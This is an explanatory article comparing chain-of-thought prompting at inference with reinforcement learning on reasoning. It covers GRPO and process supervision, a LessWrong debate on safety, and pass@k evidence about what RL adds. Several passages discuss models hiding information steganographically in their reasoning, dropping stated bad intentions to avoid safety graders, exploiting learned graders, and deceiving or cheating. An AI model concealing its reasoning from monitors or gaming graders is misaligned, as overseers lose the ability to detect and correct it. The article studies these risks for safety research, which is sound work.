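# Chain-of-Thought at Inference Only or Rewarded in Training: Effects on Capability and Alignment

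## What are the two routes, and what exactly is rewarded?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a large language model writes while it works on a problem, before or between its answers and actions. For example, a model asked to add several numbers may list them, add them one by one and then state the total. Developers can get a model to write this text in two ways. They can ask for it when they use the model, through the prompt or the software around the model, without changing the model's weights. Or they can train for it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and each update to its weights makes the successful attempts more likely.

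The chain of thought matters for safety because people and monitoring programs can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that this gives overseers a chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. Researchers disagree on whether training a model to reason improves or reduces that chance. The answer depends on how much reasoning the trained model ends up doing without writing it down, and on how hard the model is to align, which means getting it to behave as its developers intend.

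### Tokens and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run of the network over the text so far. In a forward pass, numbers that represent the text go through a fixed stack of layers in order and come out as a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass. The numbers computed between layers never appear as text.

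Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. In one pass, information moves only upwards through these layers, so lower layers cannot use a result computed near the top. This limits how many dependent steps the model can run in sequence before it must write a token. The limit is usually called serial depth, and a calculation that needs more consecutive steps cannot finish in one pass.

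A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Suppose it has to add eight numbers and has reached 17 + 11 = 28. Once it has written "28", it can take that number in at the first layer on the next pass and use all its layers for the next addition. Korbak and colleagues compare the written text to working memory and conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer has to pass through that text at some point.

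This claim applies only to long serial chains of reasoning, because short ones fit inside a single forward pass. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning. The claim also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the text. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, though Korbak and colleagues expect it to use them roughly as people do, because it learned language from human writing. The claim also depends on the model's architecture. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point to research models that reason in continuous internal states instead of words. They also cite media reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that its GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer", a design that does more work before each token by sending internal states through the same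 layers several times.

### Reasoning at inference only

Inference is the use of a model after training. The simplest way to get a CoT at inference is to prompt for one, either with a few worked examples for the model to imitate or with only an instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

A second technique is to sample several solutions to the same problem and use them to choose one answer. The solutions differ because the software draws each token by chance. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew 96 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. A developer can also train a separate model to score the solutions and keep the one with the highest score. Training the scorer doesn't change the model that writes the reasoning.

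A scaffold is a program that calls the model repeatedly, for example once to make a plan, once to carry out each part of it, and once to check the result. It passes the output of one call to the next call or to a tool such as a code interpreter.

An inference-only model may still have been trained with rewards, since chat models usually go through some RL that favours helpful and harmless answers. If a user prompts such a model to think aloud, it writes its reasoning in the same place as its answers, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this text is under the same pressure to look good as any other output. The second route differs in that the model reasons in writing during RL, and the reward for the result changes how it reasons.

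### Reasoning under reinforcement learning

In *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes its reasoning in a marked-off block, then its answer. A program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, which is a large part of the appeal because raw training data rarely contains chains of thought (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*).

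The clearest public case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers took a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating human demonstrations. They used a prompt template that instructed the model to reason before answering. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled solutions per question. The solutions grew steadily longer during training, although the reward had no term for length.

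To see what such training does to the reasoning, write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the CoT and $y$ for the answer. The model, with weights $\theta$, draws $c$ from $p_\theta(c|x)$ and then $y$ from $p_\theta(y|x,c)$. Training tries to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta(c|x),\; y \sim p_\theta(y|x,c)}\,[R(y)]$$

The reward $R(y)$ depends on the answer alone. The CoT does not appear in it, so one might expect the training to leave the CoT untouched. The gradient, which is the direction in which an update moves the weights, shows why this is wrong. For a single prompt the expectation is a sum over all possible pairs of CoT and answer:

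$$J(\theta) = \sum_{c,\,y} p_\theta(c|x)\; p_\theta(y|x,c)\; R(y)$$

Changing the weights changes the probabilities and leaves $R(y)$ alone. For any probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Hence:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|x) \;+\; R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x,c)\,\big]$$

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the standard RL update into two terms, both multiplied by the same reward-based weight. The left term changes the CoT itself, and is included because the CoT influences which answer follows. The right term makes a rewarded answer more likely after a given CoT.

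One more step shows what the left-hand term favours. Hold a CoT fixed and average over the answers that might follow it. The term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,V(c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|x)\,\big], \qquad V(c) = \sum_y p_\theta(y|x,c)\,R(y)$$

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V(c)$ is the probability that this CoT ends in a right answer. So an outcome-only reward reinforces a CoT according to its success rate, regardless of its content.

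In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, typically the average reward for the same question. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled solution makes the gradient less noisy without changing it on average. The adjusted reward, called the advantage, is positive for a solution that did better than the baseline and negative for one that did worse. Because $\log p_\theta(c|x)$ is a sum over the tokens of the CoT, the same advantage multiplies every token's contribution to the gradient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the method's main problem, because one final reward has to supervise many tokens.

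### A worked example

Take the question about primes again, and suppose the model samples four solutions.

- A lists the eight primes correctly and adds them up to 77.
- B wrongly counts 1 as a prime, then slips in the addition (its list sums to 78) and lands on 77 by luck.
- C forgets the 2 and correctly adds the remaining seven numbers to 75.
- D lists the eight primes correctly but slips in the addition and gets 67.

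The checker scores only the final numbers, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here both are 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D.

Training pushes up the probability of every token in A and B, including B's claim that 1 is a prime, and pushes down the probability of every token in C and D, including C's correct addition and D's correct list. If A and D word their lists identically and are equally long, the pushes on the shared opening cancel, leaving a net effect on the tokens where the two solutions differ.

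Training on many samples mostly corrects errors like B's, because counting 1 as a prime usually leads to 78 and a reward of 0. Faulty reasoning survives when it regularly reaches the right answer.

The size of each advantage depends on how rare success is in the group. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Lambert reports that some training recipes drop such groups and refill the batch. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and can add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but neither measure checks whether the reasoning is sound.

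### Three meanings of "rewarding the chain of thought"

People use this phrase for three different practices, and most disputes on the subject turn on which one they have in mind.

The example above uses outcome reward, which depends only on the result. Training changes the CoT only because the CoT led to that result. Korbak and colleagues liken a CoT trained this way to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes without anyone scoring them directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training was close to pure outcome reward. It rewarded accuracy and format, and the format reward checked that the reasoning was between the right markers without judging its content. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned graders for the reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale RL.

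Then there is step-by-step grading for correctness, which researchers call process supervision. A grader reads each step and marks whether it is right. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO for this case. It normalises the step scores across the whole group, and each token receives the sum of the scores from its own step to the end. Suppose a grader marks the list and the addition in each of the four solutions separately, each on its own merits. The pushes then look quite different:

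| Solution | Outcome reward, all tokens | Step grading, tokens of the list | Step grading, tokens of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right list, right addition | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B: wrong list, wrong addition, lucky answer | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| C: wrong list, right addition | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| D: right list, wrong addition | −1 | 0 | −1 |

B now goes down and C's addition goes up. The grading is still imperfect, because the wrong list in C and the right list in D both end up at zero once the later step is included in the sum.

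Early research on step grading tested whether it improves mathematics. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used grade-school word problems and measured how often models gave wrong final answers and how often solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step. Models trained on answer correctness and models trained to imitate human-written solutions had similar final-answer error rates (23.5% and 22.3%). But a model that started from a few prompted examples and then trained on final answers still had a faulty step in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, even when a reward model picked the best of its samples. The rate was 3.8% for their best system with step-graded RL.

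That gap is uncertain because the human raters disagreed a good deal, and the plausible ranges (2.1% to 22.8%, and 0.5% to 7.1%) overlap. The step-graded system had also begun by imitating human solutions. A model that started the same way but then trained only on final answers reached 3.7% when a reward model selected among its samples. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the human-written solutions and the selection, and less from rewarding steps during RL.

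*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) did this on a larger scale at OpenAI. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

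In this comparison, the paper is a study of better selection at inference, not evidence for rewarding a model's reasoning in training. The labels trained only the reward model. The model that wrote the solutions received no RL, which the paper states was intentional.

Human step labels are expensive, so later work looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the main one, which samples several continuations from a given step and scores the step by the share that reach the right answer. This is closer to outcome reward than to step grading, since nobody reads the step and the score estimates the success rate $V$ for a partial CoT. Step-level rewards remain in use. For example, *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) gives each action in a long reading task its own reward and applies it only to the tokens that produced that action.

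The remaining practice is to grade the CoT for safety, style or length, rather than for whether it solves the problem. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was trained with several rewards of this type. Because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the CoT that were in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. A safety grader scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. The helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, because the developers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. R1 therefore received outcome, style and safety rewards, and describing it as "trained with outcome-based RL" leaves out the rewards applied to its CoT, which safety researchers worry about most.

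Rewards also commonly target length, since long reasoning costs money. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures each step's importance by how much it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer, divides a length penalty among the steps according to their importance, and combines this penalty with an outcome reward.

Korbak and colleagues classify scoring for correctness, style, length and offensive content as process supervision, because each scores the reasoning directly. The distinction between correctness and safety grading still matters for oversight. A correctness grader penalizes bad steps in the reasoning, but a safety grader may penalize the open statement of a bad intention, and a model can avoid that penalty by keeping the intention and leaving out the statement.

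### Faithfulness, monitorability and controllability

A CoT is faithful to the extent that it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. Davies and Bearman write that its contents should match the computation the model performed.

Monitorability is how well a reader of the CoT can predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a CoT can be monitorable without being fully faithful, since it may hold useful evidence even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

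CoT controllability is how often a model follows instructions about how to write its CoT, such as using capitals or leaving out a certain word. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis explain in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) that researchers use it as a proxy for the ability to disguise reasoning from a monitor, which is hard to measure directly.

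## Why might training on reasoning give a system that is easier to align?

The argument that reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning could help safety comes from comments on a post that argues the opposite. Nadav Brandes published *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* around December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A few months earlier, OpenAI had introduced o1, its first model trained by RL to reason at length. Brandes wanted AI companies to keep training models mainly to predict text. He accepted RL from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, and software that chains many model calls together. He objected to what he calls open-ended RL, which aims to make a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems.

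One commenter, a machine-learning researcher, disagreed, arguing that chain of thought gets better results from the same base model, so less of the work happens inside the network and more in text that people can read. The commenter considers strong reasoning inside the forward pass the most dangerous capability a model can have.

Brandes had made much the same point in April 2023. In *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, he wrote that a system built from chained model calls would have to write down any plan to betray its operators, unless the whole thought fitted into a single call to the network. Both think a safer system has a weak forward pass and does its hard thinking in plain language, but they disagree about whether RL leads to such a system.

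### The two options

The commenter says developers can either build a regular model and add CoT at inference, for instance through the prompt, or reward the model on its CoT during training. The commenter says only the first approach produces much more capable forward passes, and expects models built the second way to be easier to align.

A developer who wants a certain level of performance can get part of the way by prompting for a CoT, but the commenter thinks a model trained on web text will never be very good at long chains of reasoning. The developer would therefore need a stronger base model to reach that level, and a stronger model can also do more in each forward pass. With RL, the developer can keep the weaker base model and teach it to make better use of written steps.

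The commenter uses "Reward it based on CoT" to mean outcome reward, not a grader reading the reasoning. The commenter wants no safety reward in the initial training of the reasoning model, because that could teach it to hide things, and would leave safety checks to a separate model that writes the final output. The argument therefore does not support training that penalises a model for what its CoT contains.

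### The modular-arithmetic example

When Brandes asked why RL would keep reasoning out of the forward pass, the commenter answered with a thought experiment about modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third (6 + 2 mod 5 is 3). A developer pretrains two models on web text, with "GPT large" having more parameters than "GPT small". The developer then fine-tunes both on modular addition questions paired with their answers, so that each learns to output the answer immediately. GPT large becomes very good at this, but GPT small does not.

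The developer now writes a second dataset with the same sums, adding instructions to plan an approach, solve the problem step by step and occasionally reflect on the work. The developer trains GPT small on these prompts and, whenever it gets the right answer, rewards the entire chain of thought, not only the answer token. GPT small ends up as good at modular addition as GPT large.

The commenter would much rather have GPT small. It failed at these sums before RL, so it is probably not solving them internally and then writing a plausible explanation. An overseer can read its steps and confirm that it is doing modular arithmetic. GPT large does everything in one pass, and it may have learned a shortcut that matches modular addition on the training examples but fails elsewhere, such as on negative numbers. Mathematicians usually take −2 mod 5 to be 3, while some programming languages return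 −2, and GPT small's CoT would probably show which rule it was following.

The commenter also proposes ways to check whether the CoT can be trusted. One is to paraphrase it periodically, or translate it into another language and back, to guard against steganography (hiding information in text that looks innocent). Suppose GPT small writes "6 plus 2 is 8, and taking away 5 leaves 3". If it still answers 3 after another program rewords the first half of that sentence, it did not need a secret message hidden in the exact wording. Another check is to change a step to something plausible but wrong, such as "6 plus 2 is 9". The model is relying on the text if it now answers 4, but got the answer some other way if it still answers 3.

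*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) applied the paraphrase check to earlier models and found similar performance with paraphrased reasoning, which suggests that the particular phrasing was not what made the reasoning useful. It also found that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger ones, and that models were less faithful on easier versions of addition tasks. Both findings fit the commenter's intuition that a model relies on its written steps when it cannot solve the problem without them. But the study predates o1, so it cannot show whether RL on reasoning changes these results.

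The claim that GPT small "couldn't do it before" is also weaker than it looks, because it describes the model before RL, and the overseer has to deal with the model after RL. The failed fine-tuning is better evidence, because if training the model directly to answer silently did not work, training it to write out solutions probably did not teach it that skill by accident. A developer could check by asking the trained GPT small to answer without writing anything.

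A larger difficulty is that the example does not compare the two options. It compares a large model that answers directly with a small model that reasons, and nobody in it prompts either model for a CoT:

| | Fine-tuned to answer at once | Prompted for a CoT, no RL | RL on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT small | fails | not considered | succeeds |
| GPT large | succeeds | not considered | not considered |

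The middle column, which represents the first option, is empty. GPT small might have managed sums this short with only an instruction to work step by step, in which case prompting would not have needed a bigger model than RL. GPT large was also specially trained to answer silently, which a developer planning to prompt it for a CoT would have no reason to do. The example does show why one might prefer written reasoning to silent reasoning at equal skill, but Brandes already agreed with that.

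### What Brandes said in reply

Brandes rejects holding capability fixed. He thinks developers should first make sure they stay below a dangerous level of capability, and only then ask which way of reaching the chosen level is more transparent and controllable. He agrees that systems without open-ended RL would be much weaker, but calls this "a feature, not a bug" because he thinks society would benefit from slower progress.

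This objection is strong because the commenter concedes that RL adds risk to any given base model. The commenter would consider Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google, riskier than the plain Gemini 2.0 Flash, and prefers RL only when comparing equally capable systems. The commenter argues that economic and political incentives will drive capabilities up regardless, so the useful question is how developers increase them. The commenter also thinks a dangerous capability can be acceptable behind robust safeguards, citing GPT-4, which had knowledge useful for building weapons but usually refused to share it. Brandes still puts limiting capability first. Experiments on models can't settle this part of the dispute, since it depends on whether anyone can slow development.

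He also questions whether a readable system needs RL, since a scaffold around a simple language model also produces its intermediate text in ordinary language. In his 2023 post, he expected such scaffolds to improve faster than base models because anyone can experiment with them, while only a few companies can train a leading model. He suggested having an independently trained model report worrying thoughts in the CoT, having people read samples, and looking for conclusions that do not follow from the previous steps.

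Others on the forum shared this hope. A commenter on *On the future of language models* estimated a better than 90% chance that a concerted effort could build safe scaffolded agents that automate nearly all human-level alignment research and are unable to do any non-trivial planning towards a goal within a single forward pass. This forecast depends on the concerted effort taking place.

The commenter agrees that scaffolds need no RL but doubts they will be good enough to compete. The commenter notes that OpenAI did not lose interest in building GPT-4 when people found that CoT prompting improved GPT-3.5's scores. Brandes partly concedes this in a footnote to his later post, saying he may have been too optimistic about how much commercial effort would go into better systems without better underlying models.

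Brandes's remaining objections concern what RL does to the model. Ordinary language modelling trains the model to predict one token at a time, whereas RL also gives an early token credit for what happens much later in the sequence. He argues that this rewards planning ahead, and with it strategic and agentic behaviour. His 2023 post imagines two language models that answer equally well, one of which can also write text that lets its future self carry out a plan no human would understand. Next-token prediction gives that second model no advantage, he argues, but a reward for results could give it one whenever the plan helps.

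For the same reason, Brandes distrusts the CoT. If a model could solve more problems by packing private information into sentences that look like ordinary logic, outcome reward would reinforce those sentences. He expects that with strong enough incentives, models would find ways around attempts to stop this.

The commenter accepts that private information is a problem by default but thinks it is far easier to deal with than working out what happens inside a network with 100 billion parameters. The commenter also argues that overseers can anticipate a written plan more easily than one stored in the network's activations, and asks why RLHF should escape these worries, since it is RL too. Brandes answers that RLHF adds little capability and that planning ahead does not help much with writing a passage that a user will like. RLHF therefore differs from other RL only in degree, and the difference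 would shrink if people began rating the results of long tasks.

Brandes's most direct challenge to the two-option argument is that an internal process nobody can read still produces every token of a CoT. He says RL makes that process more powerful. Another participant in the thread describes the visible CoT as a projection of the hidden reasoning into words, so someone reading it may not notice when something has gone wrong. If they are right, RL may improve both the text and the forward pass.

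### Five premises

The case for training on reasoning needs all of the following to hold:

1. RL reaches the same capability with a weaker forward pass than prompting would need.
2. RL does not itself strengthen the forward pass.
3. The CoT stays informative while RL is training it.
4. RL adds no misaligned aims that outweigh the benefit of readable reasoning.
5. Developers will use RL instead of building stronger base models.

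Researchers could test whether RL allows a system to perform equally well with a weaker forward pass. They could find a prompted system and an RL-trained system with equal scores, then make both answer without writing any reasoning. If the prompted system did no better than the RL-trained one, that would count against the premise. So would evidence that prompting, sampling and scaffolding get most of RL's gains from the same base model, because using chain-of-thought only at inference would then not require a stronger base model.

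The commenter claims that RL "done right" discourages models from learning to reason strongly in the forward pass, which is a stronger claim than the argument requires. The arithmetic example does not show this, because GPT small was already too weak to do the sums without writing out the steps, and nothing in its training penalised unwritten reasoning. An outcome reward is the same whether the model reasons in text or in its activations. A natural test is to measure one model's no-CoT capability before and after RL. A clear rise would contradict the claim.

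A small rise would not sink the whole argument, though. Let $F_{\text{prompt}}$ be the no-CoT capability of the base model that reaches some target with prompting, and $F_{\text{RL}}$ that of the base model that reaches the same target after RL. Let $\Delta$ be whatever RL adds to no-CoT capability along the way. Training on reasoning leaves the weaker forward pass as long as

$$F_{\text{RL}} + \Delta < F_{\text{prompt}}$$

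One can measure these in no-CoT time horizons. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompting requires a base model with a 10-minute horizon and RL requires one with a 4-minute horizon. If RL adds 2 minutes, the trained model ends at 6 minutes, which is still below 10, so the argument holds. If RL adds 7 minutes, the trained model ends at 11 and the advantage is gone.

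RL-trained models would provide evidence that the CoT loses its value if their scores fell when someone paraphrased their reasoning, or if their answers stayed the same when someone corrupted a step that should matter. A monitor that caught less cheating as training went on would also be evidence. The commenter's checks cover only part of this. Paraphrasing detects information encoded in the wording, and altering steps detects text that doesn't affect the answer. A CoT that shows all its calculations correctly but omits the reason for doing them would pass both checks.

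On misaligned aims, the case for training on reasoning would be weaker if RL-trained models deceived, cheated or sought resources more often than equally capable models without such training, and reading their CoT did not make up the difference. Some researchers think this danger is severe enough to decide the matter. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* urges people not to build artificial general intelligence this way without a much better plan for making it friendly. Another commenter in the thread, whom Brandes calls Seth, pointed out that o1 and o3 were rewarded for correct answers rather than for achieving things in the world, so the usual fears did not fully apply. Brandes agreed that training on real-world tasks is far more dangerous, and worried that it would soon be common.

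The last premise is a prediction about companies. The commenter believed that OpenAI's reasoning models were already discouraging the development of GPT-5, and hoped that reasoning would work well enough on smaller models that nobody would have an incentive to build "Claude 6". Model names are a poor test of this, since a company can give any name to any model. Better evidence against the premise would be that the no-CoT capability of base models kept rising from one release to the next while developers also applied RL to them. Developers would then be adding RL to the strongest base model they could build rather than choosing between the two options, and the commenter has already agreed that RL makes a given base model riskier.

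## How much capability does each route add?

The case for training on reasoning assumes that prompting needs a stronger base model to match the capability that RL produces. This is true only if RL adds more capability than prompting does to the same base model.

### The first gains

Prompting came first. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google tested the large language model PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. PaLM got 17.9% of the problems right when the prompt contained eight solved examples with only their answers, and 56.9% when the examples included the reasoning. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 10.4% to 40.7% without any solved examples, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Wang and colleagues then raised PaLM's score to 74.4% by having it write 40 solutions to each problem and taking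 the most common answer.

Two years later, OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained with RL, scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, while its earlier model GPT-4o scored 12%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to above 70% during RL training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

These figures don't show that RL adds more than prompting. The prompting studies compared a model answering immediately with the same model writing out its reasoning. OpenAI compared two products, GPT-4o and o1, rather than one model before and after RL, and GPT-4o could already write out its reasoning.

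Even with one base model, the size of the gain depends on how well researchers used that model before training it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model scored 34.5%. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, measured 49.8% for the same model and problems. Both studies found about 74% after training with GRPO, an RL method, so RL added 40 points in the first study and 24 in the second. Yue and colleagues had left worked examples out of the prompt so that the base and trained models would get the same prompt. Karan and Du also tried a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model pick likely tokens more often. That change alone raised the base model's score to 62.8% and cut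 RL's lead to 11 points.

### Counting many attempts

A single score doesn't reveal whether RL taught the model something or only made it more reliable at what it could sometimes do already. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Drawing exactly k solutions would give a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem:

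$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k solutions that contain no correct one. For example, if 2 of 10 solutions are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong solutions, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems.

Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then usually scored higher. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

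They also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B as it practised on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, testing it on those problems and on 821 new ones (scores in %):

| Training steps | Practised, pass@1 | Practised, pass@256 | New, pass@1 | New, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

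Most of the narrowing on new problems comes late in the run. At 128 problems per step, the run had gone through its training set about 10 times by step 150 and nearly 29 times by step 450. Between those steps, the model's single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. That looks like overfitting, and a larger or more varied training set might have narrowed the model less.

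Yue and colleagues have other evidence that trained models draw on solutions their base models already had. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Measured by perplexity, the base model also predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as it did its own most predictable ones, though this check covered only two problems. They conclude that RL makes a model find existing solutions more often without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

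This conclusion is plausible because a model trained with outcome reward learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled solutions fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning therefore provide no signal.

### Could the base models be guessing?

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts can guess it by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such guesses inflate base models' scores at large k. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They had another language model check each CoT several times, and they manually checked cases where a model sometimes reached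 the right answer but the checker rejected all its reasoning.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by RL on 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised its solutions. The effect was weaker elsewhere. On MATH500 the base model could reason its way to most answers given enough attempts, and on Minerva RL brought no improvement, probably because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

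Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest problems the base model solved, they found that 24 of 25 on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024 had at least one sound solution. Six AIME problems are too few to rule out that guessing matters. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but their checker is itself a reasoning model and may favour reasoning in its own style. Neither check is decisive, though the result on AIME 2025 is hard to explain if RL only changes how often the model produces solutions that the base model can already find within a thousand attempts.

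Programming should give clearer evidence, since a wrong program rarely passes all its tests by luck, but the two teams disagree here too. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in code as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept its lead over its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. But the starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the result doesn't show what RL adds to a plain base model.

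Wen and colleagues credit the improvement to pretraining, which already makes sound reasoning more likely than unsound reasoning to end in a right answer. However, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure that it depends on the written reasoning, or that a reader could work it out from that reasoning.

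### One set of results, two readings

An invented example shows how both teams can disagree about the same results. Two models each attempt four problems 100 times, and a checker reads the reasoning behind every correct answer. All of the trained model's correct answers rest on sound reasoning.

| Problem | Base model, correct answers | Base model, correct with sound reasoning | RL-trained model, correct answers |
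|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 95 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives these scores:

| | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 13% | 46% |
| pass@10 | 49% | 73% |
| pass@100 | 100% | 75% |
| CoT-pass@100 | 50% | 75% |

Yue and colleagues' view implies that the base model could solve all four problems, and that RL made it more reliable on three of them but unable to solve D. Wen and colleagues' view implies that the base model guessed on C and D, and that RL taught it to solve C.

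More sampling could change either interpretation. With 10,000 attempts, the base model might have produced a sound solution to C, which would mean RL only raised a very small probability of solving it. The trained model may also still be able to solve D, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Part of the dispute is therefore about how rarely a model can solve a problem and still count as able to solve it.

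For most users the first row matters more than the third, because pass@100 is useful only if someone can recognise the one right answer among a hundred. Majority voting would probably let the base model get A right, where 40 solutions reach the same answer, but not C, where only two do. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) makes the related criticism that pass@k shows whether a correct solution is reachable but not how the model spreads its probability across the possible answers.

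### Longer training and better problems

Perhaps the runs that Yue and colleagues studied were too short or too narrow. In a 2025 study of prolonged RL, Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments often covered only one subject and stopped before the model really began to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team saw new reasoning patterns after RL but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

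*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses a curriculum to try to fix the missing training signal on unsolved problems. A curriculum controls which problems a model practises as it improves, for instance by moving from easier to harder ones. The paper claims that this can take a model beyond its base, meaning that the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts.

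A higher pass@k still does not prove that a model has gained new ability. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour solutions to which it already assigned high probability, without using any information about which ones were correct. A mild version of this training raised pass@k at large k, presumably by bringing out solutions that the model could already produce but rarely did. Talwar and colleagues also cite work in which rewards barely related to correctness improved mathematics scores, and a study in which a single training example recovered most of the usual gain, though one example seems unlikely to teach a model much new mathematics.

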